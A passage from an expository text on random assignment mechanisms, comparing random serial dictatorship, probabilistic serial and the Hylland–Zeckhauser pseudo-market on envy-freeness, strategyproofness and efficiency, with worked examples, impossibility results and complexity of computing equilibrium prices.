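The lotteries then form a matrix, and the organizer draws an assignment from it as before. Agents never see the prices or buy anything themselves. Hylland and Zeckhauser thought that reporting utilities once would take agents much less time than choosing a new lottery every time the prices changed.

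For the three agents with identical rankings, prices of 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c clear the market. An agent can afford b for certain, or a lottery with equal chances of a and c. The first two agents prefer the lottery and the third prefers b, which gives the arrangement in the table.

Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example with 21 people and three positions, A, B and C, with seven places each. The market-clearing prices are 10/7, 8/7 and 0. Six people rank the positions A, B, C, valuing A at 100, C at 0 and B somewhere in between. The one who values B at 86 gets a 7/8 chance of B, worth about 75. The others, who value B at 71 or less, get a 7/10 chance of A, worth 70. The three people who rank C first get it for certain, because it is free. Equal budgets thus don't give people equally good outcomes, but Hylland and Zeckhauser saw nothing unfair in guaranteeing an unpopular position to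 someone who likes it.

An agent who multiplies all their reported utilities by ten does not change the outcome, but the same exaggeration would help them under a mechanism that maximized the sum of reported utilities.

Hylland and Zeckhauser show that market-clearing prices may not exist if people start with equal shares of each object instead of equal amounts of artificial money. Suppose position A has one place and position B has two, and two people prefer A while the third prefers B. Everyone starts with a 1/3 chance of A and a 2/3 chance of B. If A costs more than B, the two people who prefer A can't afford more of it than they already have, so no one buys the third person's share of A. If A costs the same as B or less, both of them want A for certain, but it has only one place. If each person instead starts with one unit of artificial money, prices of 2 for A and 0 for B clear the market.

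### Why there is no envy, and why the result is efficient

All agents face the same prices and have the same budget, so each could have afforded any other agent's lottery. The lottery the mechanism buys for an agent is at least as good as any of these by the agent's reported utilities, so the matrix is envy-free for those utilities. The argument requires only that agents get the best lottery they can afford, so Becker and colleagues can extend it to preferences that expected utility doesn't describe.

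Hylland and Zeckhauser prove ex ante efficiency by adding up costs. Suppose that another matrix made someone better off and no one worse off.

- The agent who gains could not have afforded the new lottery, so it costs more than the old one.
- No other agent's new lottery can cost less than their old one. If it did, the agent could have afforded it, and the mechanism would have bought it as an equally good but cheaper lottery, or as a better one.

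The new lotteries therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But both matrices give out exactly one of each object, so both cost the sum of all the prices. This is a contradiction, so no such matrix exists.

The second step needs the rule about buying the cheapest lottery. Suppose one housemate wants the front room and the other has no preference. With prices of 2 for the front room and 0 for the back room, each could buy a half chance of the front room, and the market would clear. But the second housemate gains nothing from that half chance, and the first would like it. The rule makes the second housemate take the free room. When rankings are strict, the rule makes no difference. An agent with money left over could always use it to move some probability to their favorite object, unless they already have that object for certain. All of an agent's best lotteries therefore cost the same.

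### The three-person example

In the running example, agent 1 ranks the objects a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. Let t be agent 2's reported middle value, and suppose that it is at least 1/2. The following prices clear the market:

- 3/(1 + t) for a,
- 3t/(1 + t) for b, and
- 0 for c.

Agent 1 spends the whole budget on a, getting it with probability (1 + t)/3 and the free object c otherwise. Agent 3 spends the whole budget on b, getting it with probability (1 + t)/(3t) and c otherwise. Their values for their second choices don't affect what they buy, because agent 1's second choice is free and agent 3's second choice costs more than the first.

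For agent 2, b is worth t times as much as a, and it also costs t times as much. A unit of money therefore buys the same expected utility, (1 + t)/3, whether agent 2 spends it on a or on b, so the mechanism can give agent 2 whatever the others leave. They leave a (2 − t)/3 chance of a and a (2t − 1)/(3t) chance of b, which together cost exactly 1.

With t = 0.64, the prices are about 1.83, 1.17 and 0, and the matrix is as follows.

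| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 0 | 0.453 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.146 | 0.401 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.854 | 0.146 |

Agents 1 and 3 envy no one, whatever their middle values are. Agent 2 envies no one either, because it values all three lotteries at 0.547, but this holds at only one value of t. The next table shows how agent 2 would value the same lotteries with other utilities.

| Agent 2's true t | Own lottery | Agent 1's lottery | Agent 3's lottery |
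|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.526 | 0.547 | 0.427 |
| 0.64 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
| 0.80 | 0.570 | 0.547 | 0.683 |

Below 0.64, agent 2 would envy agent 1, and above 0.64, agent 2 would envy agent 3. The matrix is therefore envy-free for the reported utilities but not sd-envy-free. We can also see that it isn't sd-envy-free without using the utilities, since agents 1 and 2 both rank a first but have different chances of getting it.

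The three mechanisms compare as follows when t is 0.64.

| | RSD | PS | Pseudo-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's chance of a | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.547 |
| Agent 2's expected utility | 0.607 | 0.660 | 0.547 |
| Agent 3's chance of b | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.854 |

Agents 1 and 3 do best under the pseudo-market, while agent 2 does worst under it. All three matrices are envy-free at t = 0.64. They are also ex ante efficient, because agents 1 and 3 would give up some probability of getting their favorite object only on terms that agent 2 would refuse. Asking for utilities therefore changes who does well here, but it doesn't make everyone better off, as it did when the rankings were identical.

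### Lying about utilities

A cardinal mechanism is envy-free if the matrix it produces is always envy-free for the reported utilities. It is strategyproof if an agent can never raise their true expected utility by misreporting, whatever their true utilities are and whatever the others report.

Under a cardinal mechanism, agents can rank the objects truthfully but still lie about the differences in utility between them. Such lies don't affect the outcome of an ordinal mechanism. RSD therefore remains strategyproof when agents report utilities, as long as it uses only the order of those utilities.

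The pseudo-market isn't strategyproof. Suppose agent 2's true middle value is 0.64 and the others report truthfully. The formulas above give the results of several reports agent 2 could make.

| Agent 2 reports t as | Agent 2's chances of a, b, c | True value of own lottery | True value of agent 1's lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500, 0, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.64 (true) | 0.453, 0.146, 0.401 | 0.547 | 0.547 |
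| 0.80 | 0.400, 0.250, 0.350 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| 0.95 | 0.350, 0.316, 0.334 | 0.552 | 0.650 |

Overstating the value of b raises agent 2's expected utility from about 0.547 to 0.560. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe two opposing effects of such a lie. It can move prices in the liar's favor, but it also makes the mechanism buy a lottery that is not the best one for the liar's true utilities. Here, the price of a falls from 1.83 to 1.67, which helps agent 2, who spends most of the budget on a. But the mechanism also spends a third of the budget on b, and at these prices agent 2 would be better off spending everything on a, as agent 1 does.

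If agent 2 reports a middle value r of at least 1/2, the true expected utility is

(2 − r)/3 + t(2r − 1)/(3r).

This is highest at r = √t, where it exceeds the truthful value by (1 − √t)²/3. For t = 0.64, the best such report is 0.8 and the gain is about 0.013. Hylland and Zeckhauser's example of a beneficial lie follows the same formula, although all three people in it have the same ranking. The second person, whose true utilities are 100, 60 and 0, gains most by reporting 100, 77.46 and 0, which raises their expected utility from 53.3 to 55.0.

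After agent 2 lies, their true utilities value agent 1's lottery at 0.600 and their own at 0.560, so they envy agent 1. Under the reported middle value of 0.8, both lotteries are worth 0.600, so the matrix is still envy-free for the reports. The fairness guarantee covers only reported utilities.

The guarantee still holds for each agent who tells the truth, whatever the others do, so agents 1 and 3 envy no one after agent 2's lie. But a truthful agent can lose from another's lie. Agent 3's chance of b falls from 0.854 to 0.750, while agent 1's chance of a rises from 0.547 to 0.600.

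As He and colleagues note, Zhou showed in 1990 that strategyproofness conflicts with other desirable properties, so the problem isn't peculiar to this mechanism.

### Incentives in larger groups

Agent 2 can move prices because the mechanism uses agent 2's indifference among many lotteries to clear the market. Hylland and Zeckhauser call such a person influential. They say that unless people's utilities happen to coincide, the number of influential people is at most the number of positions minus two, so there is at most one when there are three positions.

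They expected the problem to disappear in large groups. In one of their examples, 81 people compete for three positions with 27 places each. Everyone values the first position at 100 and the last at 0, but each person values the middle one differently, at whole numbers from 90 down to 10. The person who values it at 60 is influential but would lose by any misreport.

We can enlarge our example in the same way, with q copies of each object and q agents of each kind. When t is 0.64, the best misreport of the middle value gains 0.013 with q = 1, 0.0003 with q = 2, and nothing with q = 3 or more. The other agents with the same utilities as agent 2 are also indifferent between spending money on a and on b, so they can shift their spending to offset most of the change caused by one agent's misreport, and prices hardly move.

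Hylland and Zeckhauser gave no general proof that the pseudo-market is asymptotically incentive compatible, meaning that the possible gain from lying vanishes as the market grows. He and colleagues proved this almost forty years later, assuming that the economy is regular, a technical condition that ensures equilibrium prices are well defined. Azevedo and Budish had earlier shown that the mechanism is strategyproof in the large, but only with equal budgets and a fixed, finite set of possible utility functions. The proof by He and colleagues needs neither assumption.

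Their version also allows for priorities, such as those schools give to local children. Each object has a priority cutoff. Agents above it get the object free, agents below it can't buy the object at any price, and agents at the cutoff pay. Artificial money thus replaces the lottery that school districts normally use to choose among applicants with equal priority.

### From envy-freeness to incentives

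Envy-freeness and strategyproofness are more closely related in a large market. We saw earlier that the usual argument for RSD being envy-free is wrong, because an agent who copies another's report also changes the lottery that goes with it. This objection no longer applies in a market so large that one report doesn't affect the lotteries. Agents in effect choose from a fixed menu with one lottery for each possible report. An agent who lies gets a lottery meant for someone else, which no agent prefers to their own if the matrix is envy-free.

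Echenique, Erlanson and Vakarova (2026), in *Fairness and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, turn this idea into a bound for finite groups. Their paper, published in November, is mainly about agents who receive bundles, such as a sequence of dormitory rooms over four years, but it also covers the assignment problem. They assume a finite list of possible utility functions, or types. The method has three steps:

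1. Before anyone reports, the organizer specifies a reference economy, with the expected share of agents of each type and the number of places per agent.
2. The organizer finds a random assignment for this economy that is envy-free and ex ante efficient. It maximizes a weighted sum of the types' expected utilities, and the organizer records the weights.
3. When the real reports arrive, the mechanism maximizes the same weighted sum for the actual group. If several random assignments do so, it picks the one closest to the reference.

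The result is always ex ante efficient for the reported utilities. If the group matches the reference economy exactly, the result is also envy-free. One false report among N changes the shares of the types by order 1/N, and Echenique and colleagues prove that the liar gains at most order 1/N. If the match is only approximate, the upper bounds on envy and on gains from lying grow with the mismatch.

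The guarantee applies to any actual set of reports close to the reference, even if the other agents are lying, whereas strategyproofness in the large averages over what the others might report. But the organizer has to know the mix of types in advance. A university that places a similar class every year might have a good estimate, while a first-time organizer would not. The result is also weaker in one respect than Kojima and Manea's for PS, where a given agent's gain from lying eventually falls to exactly zero. But PS doesn't guarantee ex ante efficiency.

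### Finding the prices

Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that market-clearing prices always exist, but their proof doesn't show how to find them. Raising the price of any object that too many agents want and lowering the price of any that too few want can fail. Each lottery's probabilities must add up to 1, and this can make demand for an object rise with its price. Suppose that c is free, a costs 2 and b costs 0.5, and that an agent with a budget of 1 values b almost as much as a. The agent buys a 1/3 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of b. If the price of b rises to 0.6, the agent can afford less of a and makes up the difference with b, so their chance of b rises to 0.71.

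Hylland and Zeckhauser still believed that trial and error would always work eventually, and had found prices this way in every example they tried. Vazirani and Yannakakis later gave an example with four agents and four objects whose only equilibrium involves irrational numbers, so its exact probabilities can't be written as fractions. The only general method they knew for finding an exact equilibrium would have to examine more than 10⁸⁰ cases for five agents. *Settling the Complexity of Hylland–Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Liu, Tao and Yan, June 2026) proved that finding an exact equilibrium is FIXP-complete, which makes it as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a three-player game.

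An organizer could accept a small error instead. In an approximate equilibrium with error ε, each agent may overspend by up to ε and may get up to ε less expected utility than the best lottery that a budget of 1 could buy, with utilities between 0 and 1. Finding one is easy if every utility is either 0 or 1. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) proves that if utilities can also take one fixed value in between, finding an equilibrium with an error proportional to 1/N is PPAD-complete. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and no one knows an efficient method for solving them.

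*Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard at some fixed error, however large the market, assuming a conjecture about faulty circuits that OpenAI has since proved. Liu and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm with an error of about 0.0755. It is still unknown where between these two errors the problem becomes hard.

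An error of this size weakens the fairness guarantee, since another agent's lottery may cost up to 1.0755, which is more than the budget. Mixing that lottery with a little of a free object makes it affordable and lowers its value by at most about 7%. The two errors together mean that no agent can prefer another's lottery by more than about 0.15. RSD, which uses no prices, has a limit of just under 0.25 on the same scale.

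Braverman and colleagues suggest that pseudo-markets aren't more common perhaps mainly because their prices are hard to compute. These hardness results describe the worst cases, though, and small markets like our example can be solved by hand.

Even without prices, finding a matrix that is both envy-free and ex ante efficient for given utilities is PPAD-complete, according to a proof by Tröbst and Vazirani that Panageas and colleagues cite. An organizer who wants an efficient matrix quickly may therefore have to accept some envy. Vazirani and Yannakakis describe an alternative based on Nash bargaining, which chooses the matrix that maximizes the product of the agents' expected utilities. Its developers solved cases with 20,000 agents and objects in minutes on a laptop. The matrix is ex ante efficient, but an agent may value another's lottery at up to twice their own, and a lie may up to double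 an agent's expected utility. Under RSD, that envy ratio is at most √2 and agents gain nothing by lying, so the reason to prefer Nash bargaining is its efficiency.

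## Which properties can hold together

RSD is strategyproof but leaves some envy. PS and the pseudo-market remove the envy, but agents can sometimes gain by lying. Equal division ignores the reports and gives every agent an equal chance of each object, so it is both strategyproof and envy-free, whatever the agents' utilities are. But even if each of n agents had a different favorite object, equal division would give each agent only a 1/n chance of getting their favorite. Conflicts arise once the outcome has to respond to what agents want, which economists usually express as some form of efficiency.

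### Three kinds of efficiency

Ex post efficiency rules out mutually beneficial exchanges after the draw, while ex ante efficiency rules out any change of matrix that would raise someone's expected utility without lowering anyone else's. Bogomolnaia and Moulin added a standard between these two that requires only agents' rankings. A matrix is sd-efficient, or ordinally efficient, if no different matrix gives every agent a lottery that stochastically dominates the one they have.

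Ex ante efficiency implies sd-efficiency, because agents prefer a strictly dominating lottery whatever their utilities are. Sd-efficiency implies ex post efficiency. If a lottery sometimes produced an assignment that allowed a mutually beneficial exchange, making the exchange whenever that assignment came up would produce a matrix that dominates the original.

An example Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez take from Bogomolnaia and Moulin shows that ex post efficiency doesn't imply sd-efficiency. The ranking is a, b, c, d for agents 1 and 2, but b, a, d, c for agents 3 and 4. All four agents have the same chances as one another of getting their first, second, third and last choices.

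| Mechanism | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| PS | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Everyone prefers the PS lottery to the RSD lottery, although every order RSD can draw leads to an efficient assignment. If agents 1 and 2 choose first, agent 2 gets b, and if agents 3 and 4 choose first, agent 4 gets a. Agents 2 and 4 would both gain by trading these chances, but the chances belong to different draws, so no exchange after the draw can achieve this. Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that such an inefficiency can't occur with three agents or fewer, where ex post efficiency and sd-efficiency coincide.

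PS is always sd-efficient. If another matrix dominated the PS matrix, some agent would give up probability of an object x for an object y that they like better. Under PS, y must have run out before that agent started eating x. Some other agent would have to give up probability of y for an object z that they like better, and z must have run out before y did. Each object in the chain runs out earlier than the one before it. But there are only finitely many objects, so the chain would have to repeat an object, which is impossible.

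### Efficient for some utilities or for all

Sd-strategyproofness and sd-envy-freeness hold for all consistent utility functions, but sd-efficiency gives a much weaker guarantee. It excludes only changes that would be improvements under every consistent utility function, so there may still be a change that everyone would welcome given their actual utilities. Doğan, Doğan and Yıldız (2014) explain in *A New Ex-Ante Efficiency Criterion and Implications for the Probabilistic Serial Mechanism* that Andrew McLennan proved a matrix is sd-efficient exactly when it is ex ante efficient for some choice of consistent utility functions, one for each agent.

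The harder part of McLennan's theorem is finding one set of utilities that rules out every alternative matrix at once. In Balbuzanov's example of a truthful report and two lies, no single utility function ruled out both lies, because a mixture of them dominated the truth. That problem can't arise here, because a mixture of two assignment matrices is itself an assignment matrix, and no assignment matrix dominates an sd-efficient one.

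Suppose three agents all rank the objects a, b, c. The equal lottery is sd-efficient because the agents' chances of getting a top-k object always add up to k, so one agent's chance can rise only if another's falls. It is also ex ante efficient if all three agents have the same middle value t, but not if t is 0.2 for two agents and 0.8 for the third, as in the earlier example.

Heo and colleagues note that most of the literature adopted sd-efficiency with little discussion of what it means for agents' actual preferences. They propose unambiguous efficiency, which requires a matrix to be efficient for all consistent utilities. Equivalently, for any other matrix, at least one agent's current lottery must strictly dominate the lottery they would get instead.

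Unambiguous efficiency is very demanding. Heo and colleagues prove that in an unambiguously efficient matrix, any two agents share at most two objects, where sharing an object means that both have some chance of getting it. If two agents shared three objects and ranked two of them in opposite order, both would gain by trading probabilities of those two. If they ranked all three the same way, one might care mostly about getting the best and the other mostly about avoiding the worst. Both would then gain if the first gave the second some chance of the middle object in return for some chance of the other two.

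No ordinal mechanism that treats equals equally can always be unambiguously efficient, even if nobody lies. When three or more agents all have the same ranking, each must get an equal chance of every object. Any two of them then have a chance of getting the same three or more objects, which unambiguous efficiency rules out.

The loss in expected utility can be large. Suppose that all n agents have the same ranking, but one agent values their second choice almost as much as their first, while the others care almost only about their first. Equal treatment gives that one agent an expected utility of about 2/n. Heo and colleagues show that trades could raise it to almost 1 without hurting anyone. With ten agents, this gain is equivalent to moving about 80 percentage points of probability from the agent's last choice to their first.

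This problem does not arise in our running example. Heo and colleagues prove that unambiguous efficiency depends only on which entries of the matrix are positive, and the RSD, PS and pseudo-market matrices have the same positive entries. All three are unambiguously efficient. Agent 1 could gain only by taking some chance of a from agent 2, who would accept only in return for a lower chance of c. Agent 3 would then have to take a higher chance of c, their last choice, and a lower chance of b, their first.

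Doğan and colleagues compare sd-efficient matrices by the utilities for which each one maximizes the sum of expected utilities. With strict rankings, one matrix does so for more utilities than another exactly when its positive entries are a proper subset of the other's. PS is always at least as good as RSD by this test, because RSD gives some probability to every ex post efficient assignment and so has as many positive entries as an ex post efficient mechanism can. The best matrices are deterministic, so any randomization for fairness makes a matrix worse by this test.

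The same tension limits how an organizer can randomize a serial dictatorship. Heo and colleagues cite a result by Harless and Phan that the organizer can shuffle three neighboring agents in an otherwise fixed order without losing sd-efficiency. The organizer can shuffle only two neighbors without losing unambiguous efficiency. Heo and colleagues describe all ordinal mechanisms that are unambiguously efficient and strategyproof and that meet three regularity conditions. At each stage of these mechanisms, either one agent picks or two agents toss a possibly biased coin to decide who picks first.

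### Zhou's theorem for reported utilities

The pseudo-market is ex ante efficient and envy-free for the reported utilities, but it isn't strategyproof. David Gale conjectured in 1987 that no mechanism could combine efficiency, fairness and strategyproofness, and Zhou (1990) proved a stronger form of the conjecture in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*. With at least three agents and as many objects as agents, no cardinal mechanism is strategyproof, ex ante efficient and symmetric. Symmetry means that agents who report identical utility functions get the same expected utility. Envy-freeness implies symmetry, so the theorem also rules out a mechanism that is strategyproof, ex ante efficient and envy-free.

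Anno (2024), in *Note on Gale's conjecture in one-sided matching problems*, weakens the fairness condition further. It now protects only groups of agents who all value the same single object and nothing else. Each of them must get at least a 1/n chance of that object, provided that the agents outside the group leave enough of it. Like Zhou, Anno allows agents to be indifferent between objects. With three agents, the proof goes as follows:

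1. If everyone values only a, each agent gets a 1/3 chance of it.
2. Suppose that agent 2 also puts some value on b. By efficiency, agent 2 gets b whenever they don't get a. Their chance of a must stay at 1/3. If it rose, an agent who valued only a would pretend to value b as well, and if it fell, an agent who valued b very slightly would hide it.
3. By the same argument, if agent 3 also puts some value on c, their chance of a stays at 1/3 and they get c otherwise. This leaves agent 1 with a 1/3 chance of each object.
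4. Now suppose that agent 1 also values b, but less than agent 2 does. Efficiency and strategyproofness together leave all three lotteries unchanged. In particular, agent 2 keeps a 2/3 chance of b and agent 1 keeps 1/3.
5. If agent 1 instead reports valuing b more than agent 2 does, the two agents trade places. Agent 1 then has a 1/3 chance of a and a 2/3 chance of b, with no risk of c.

Agent 1 therefore gains by exaggerating how much it values b, which contradicts strategyproofness. Ex ante efficiency makes the outcome depend on which agent values b more, and only the agents know that.

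Any mechanism that guarantees each agent does at least as well as with the equal lottery also meets Anno's fairness condition, so it can't be both strategyproof and ex ante efficient. Any two of Zhou's three properties can hold together. With strict rankings, RSD lacks only ex ante efficiency, the pseudo-market lacks only strategyproofness, and a mechanism where agents pick in a fixed order lacks only symmetry.

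### Envy-freeness against ex post efficiency

Ordinal mechanisms can't guarantee ex ante efficiency. Nesterov proved that, for three or more agents, they can't even combine ex post efficiency with sd-strategyproofness and sd-envy-freeness. Apart from the labels, his proof uses our running example, in which agent 1 ranks the objects a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c.

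Ex post efficiency makes two entries of the matrix zero. Agent 3 can never get a, because whoever got b would want to swap with them. Agent 1 can never get b, their last choice, because agent 3 would have a or c and would want to swap. Envy-freeness determines the other entries. Agents 1 and 2 both rank a first, so each gets it with probability 1/2, and agent 1 gets c otherwise. Agents 2 and 3 both rank c last, so they must have the same chance of it, which is 1/4. The result is the PS matrix.

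Now suppose that agent 3 reports a, b, c. All three agents rank a first, so each gets it with probability 1/3. Agent 1 still never gets b, so agents 2 and 3, who now have the same ranking, each get b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/6. By lying, agent 3 reduces their chance of c from 1/4 to 1/6, which sd-strategyproofness forbids. We found the same lie under PS, and it would work under any mechanism that is ex post efficient and sd-envy-free, so changing the eating procedure can't remove it.

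For larger groups, Nesterov adds agents who each have a different favorite object, which the first three agents rank below a, b and c. Ex post efficiency requires that the added agents get their favorites, so the first three face the same problem as before.

### The limit of 2/n

Unanimity is an even weaker efficiency requirement. A mechanism is unanimous if it gives all agents their first choices for certain whenever those choices are all different. Basteck and Ehlers (2021), in *Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment*, proved that with three or more agents, no ordinal mechanism is unanimous, sd-strategyproof and sd-envy-free.

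They then asked what chance of getting their first choice such a mechanism can guarantee agents when all their first choices differ. That chance is at most 2/n if the mechanism always gives every agent an object.

To prove this, Basteck and Ehlers first assume that the mechanism treats all objects alike. Suppose that agent 1 ranks object a first and the other n − 1 agents all have the same ranking, with a last. Let x be each other agent's probability of getting a. Let y be that probability when agent 1 instead ranks a last and the others rank it first. Basteck and Ehlers change the rankings in small steps, using strategyproofness and envy-freeness to track the probabilities, and find that x + y = 2/n.

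There is only one a for the n − 1 others to share, so y is at most 1/(n − 1). It follows that x is at least

2/n − 1/(n − 1) = (n − 2) / [n(n − 1)].

When agent 1 is the only one who wants a, the others still get it with total probability at least (n − 2)/n, so agent 1 gets it with probability at most 2/n. The others can reorder the objects above a until each has a different first choice, without changing agent 1's chance. If a mechanism that treated objects differently exceeded the limit, averaging it over all relabelings of the objects would give a mechanism that treated them alike and still exceeded the limit.

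Basteck and Ehlers also designed a mechanism that reaches the limit, called Random-Dictatorship-cum-Equal-Division. It draws one agent at random, gives them their favorite object, and divides the remaining objects among the other agents with equal probabilities. In our example, it produces this matrix:

| Agent | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

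An agent's report affects their own lottery only if the draw picks them, and then reporting truthfully gets them their favorite. No agent envies another, whatever their utilities are. However, agent 1 now has a 1/6 chance of b, their last choice, which they never get under RSD or PS. Agent 2 gets the same lottery as under RSD, while agents 1 and 3 get lotteries that are dominated by their RSD lotteries. With ten agents, someone whose favorite no one else wants gets it only 20% of the time. That is twice as often as under equal division, but RSD and PS would give it to them for certain if all the first choices were different.

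With three agents, this is the only sd-strategyproof and sd-envy-free mechanism that always gives everyone an object and never produces an assignment that all three could improve on together. An organizer who is willing to leave agents without an object can exceed the limit. Basteck and Ehlers describe a mechanism that leaves each of the three agents with nothing 1/6 of the time. When their first choices differ, each agent gets their first choice the other 5/6 of the time.

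The conflict is worse when agents may prefer nothing to some of the objects. No strategyproof and envy-free mechanism can then guarantee that no agent is left with nothing while an object they would accept goes unused. Basteck and Ehlers (2026) measure this waste when envy-freeness is weakened to equal treatment of equals. For any ex post efficient, strategyproof mechanism with equal treatment, there are rankings for which some agent is left with nothing and an object they would accept goes unused, each with probability at least 1/6. RSD never does worse than this with four agents or three objects.

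### Sd-efficiency against equal treatment

RSD satisfies ex post efficiency, sd-strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals. With three agents, it is also sd-efficient. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that with four or more agents, no ordinal mechanism satisfies sd-efficiency, sd-strategyproofness and equal treatment of equals.

A later result gives a short proof. *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (Ben Zaquen and Holzman, 2026) shows that with four agents and four objects, RSD is the only ex post efficient and sd-strategyproof mechanism that treats equals equally. Since sd-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, a mechanism with Bogomolnaia and Moulin's three properties would have to be RSD. But in the example with two pairs of agents, PS gave everyone a better lottery than RSD did, so RSD isn't sd-efficient, and no mechanism has all three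 properties. To extend the proof to more than four agents, we can again add agents who each have a favorite object of their own.

Nesterov shows that the theorem still holds if we replace equal treatment with weak sd-envy-freeness, or with the requirement that each agent's lottery dominate the equal-probability lottery. In *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem*, Mennle and Seuken (2016) instead weaken strategyproofness by dropping swap monotonicity and keeping only upper and lower invariance, and show that the conflict remains.

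The impossibility disappears in some special settings. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2002), in *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution*, study agents who all rank the objects in the same order but may disagree about which are better than nothing. In this setting, PS is the only mechanism that is sd-efficient and strategyproof and treats equals equally. Nesterov notes that the impossibilities also weaken in large markets with many copies of each object, where RSD approaches sd-efficiency and PS approaches strategyproofness.

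### Replacing "all utilities" with "some"

These theorems about ordinal mechanisms require strategyproofness for all consistent utility functions. If they required only weak strategyproofness, PS would be a counterexample to each of them. PS is weakly strategyproof and sd-efficient, and therefore ex post efficient and unanimous. It is also sd-envy-free, which implies equal treatment.

Weakening envy-freeness helps less. RSD then satisfies all the requirements if we ask only for ex post efficiency, but if we ask for sd-efficiency, the requirements still conflict for four or more agents.

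| Efficiency required | Weak strategyproofness, sd-envy-freeness | Sd-strategyproofness, weak sd-envy-freeness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Possible (PS) | Possible (RSD) |
| Ex post efficiency | Possible (PS) | Possible (RSD) |
| Sd-efficiency | Possible (PS) | Impossible with four or more agents |

Nesterov's proof uses only one part of strategyproofness, lower invariance, which is the part that PS violates. Any other mechanism that is ex post efficient and sd-envy-free must therefore violate lower invariance too.

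Sd-efficiency already requires efficiency for only some consistent utilities, so weakening the requirement from "all" to "some" gains nothing. Requiring efficiency for all consistent utilities would conflict with equal treatment, even without strategyproofness.

### When RSD is the only possibility

Bogomolnaia and Moulin showed that with three agents and three objects, RSD is the only mechanism that is ex post efficient and sd-strategyproof and treats equals equally. Nesterov proved that for three agents this is still true if weak sd-envy-freeness replaces equal treatment. It was long unknown whether RSD was also the only mechanism with Bogomolnaia and Moulin's three properties for larger groups. Ben Zaquen and Holzman credit Basteck and Ehlers with the first counterexamples, for five or more agents and five or more objects, and then settle the remaining cases.

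| Agents | Objects | Is RSD the only such mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Any number | Yes |
| 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | Any other number | No |
| 5 or more | Any number | No |

(There are at least two objects in every case.)

To construct the alternatives, Ben Zaquen and Holzman start with a mechanism whose average over all ways of assigning the agents' roles is RSD. They adjust it for a few chosen sets of rankings and then take the average. Basteck (2025), in *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule*, reports that one of Basteck and Ehlers's alternatives dominates RSD for some rankings and gives agents higher-ranked objects on average.

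Basteck restores uniqueness by replacing strategyproofness with a stronger condition, probabilistic monotonicity. It requires that an assignment's probability not fall when agents' rankings change, provided no agent moves a new object above the one they get in that assignment. For any number of agents, RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition, is ex post efficient and treats equals equally.

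This explains why many other procedures give the same probabilities as RSD. For example, an organizer could hand out the objects at random and let the agents trade until no group wants to trade further. This procedure has all three properties, so by Basteck's theorem it must give the same probabilities as RSD.

RSD is still the only mechanism that satisfies the three conditions when agents report von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities and the mechanism may use them. This is true even though equal treatment then applies only to agents with identical utility functions, so it would allow different lotteries for agents who share a ranking. Suppose two sets of reported utilities give the same rankings. Moving from one set to the other raises no object above another, so no assignment may become less likely. The same is true in reverse, so every assignment has the same probability under both. The mechanism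 therefore depends only on the rankings, and the earlier theorem applies.

Monotonicity is the main restriction here. It refers to rankings even when agents report utilities, so any mechanism that responds to strength of preference violates it. When three agents have identical rankings, monotonicity rules out giving b to the agent who values it most, even though all three would gain.

Other conditions can also make a cardinal mechanism depend only on the rankings. Heo and colleagues cite one such result, for three agents, from *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025). It assumes efficiency, strategyproofness and a weak form of continuity. It also assumes that the names of the objects don't matter and that no agent can change what others get without changing their own lottery.

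### Four mechanisms compared

The last table covers groups of three or more agents. For the pseudo-market, "yes" means the property holds for the utilities agents report.

| Property | RSD | PS | Pseudo-market | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex post efficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sd-efficient | Only with three agents | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ex ante efficient for given utilities | No | No | Yes | No |
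| Efficient for all consistent utilities | No | No | No | No |
| Strategyproof for all consistent utilities | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weakly strategyproof | Yes | Yes | Not defined without rankings | Yes |
| Sd-envy-free | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Envy-free for given utilities | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weakly sd-envy-free | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same lottery for agents with the same ranking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
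| At least as good as the equal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

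## Preferences over lotteries that expected utility does not describe

Envy-freeness for given utilities, like the pseudo-market that provides it, assumes that agents rank lotteries by expected utility. Some people don't, but this matters less for sd-strategyproofness and sd-envy-freeness, which rely on only a small part of expected utility theory.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In the usual version, people make two choices:

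| Choice | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

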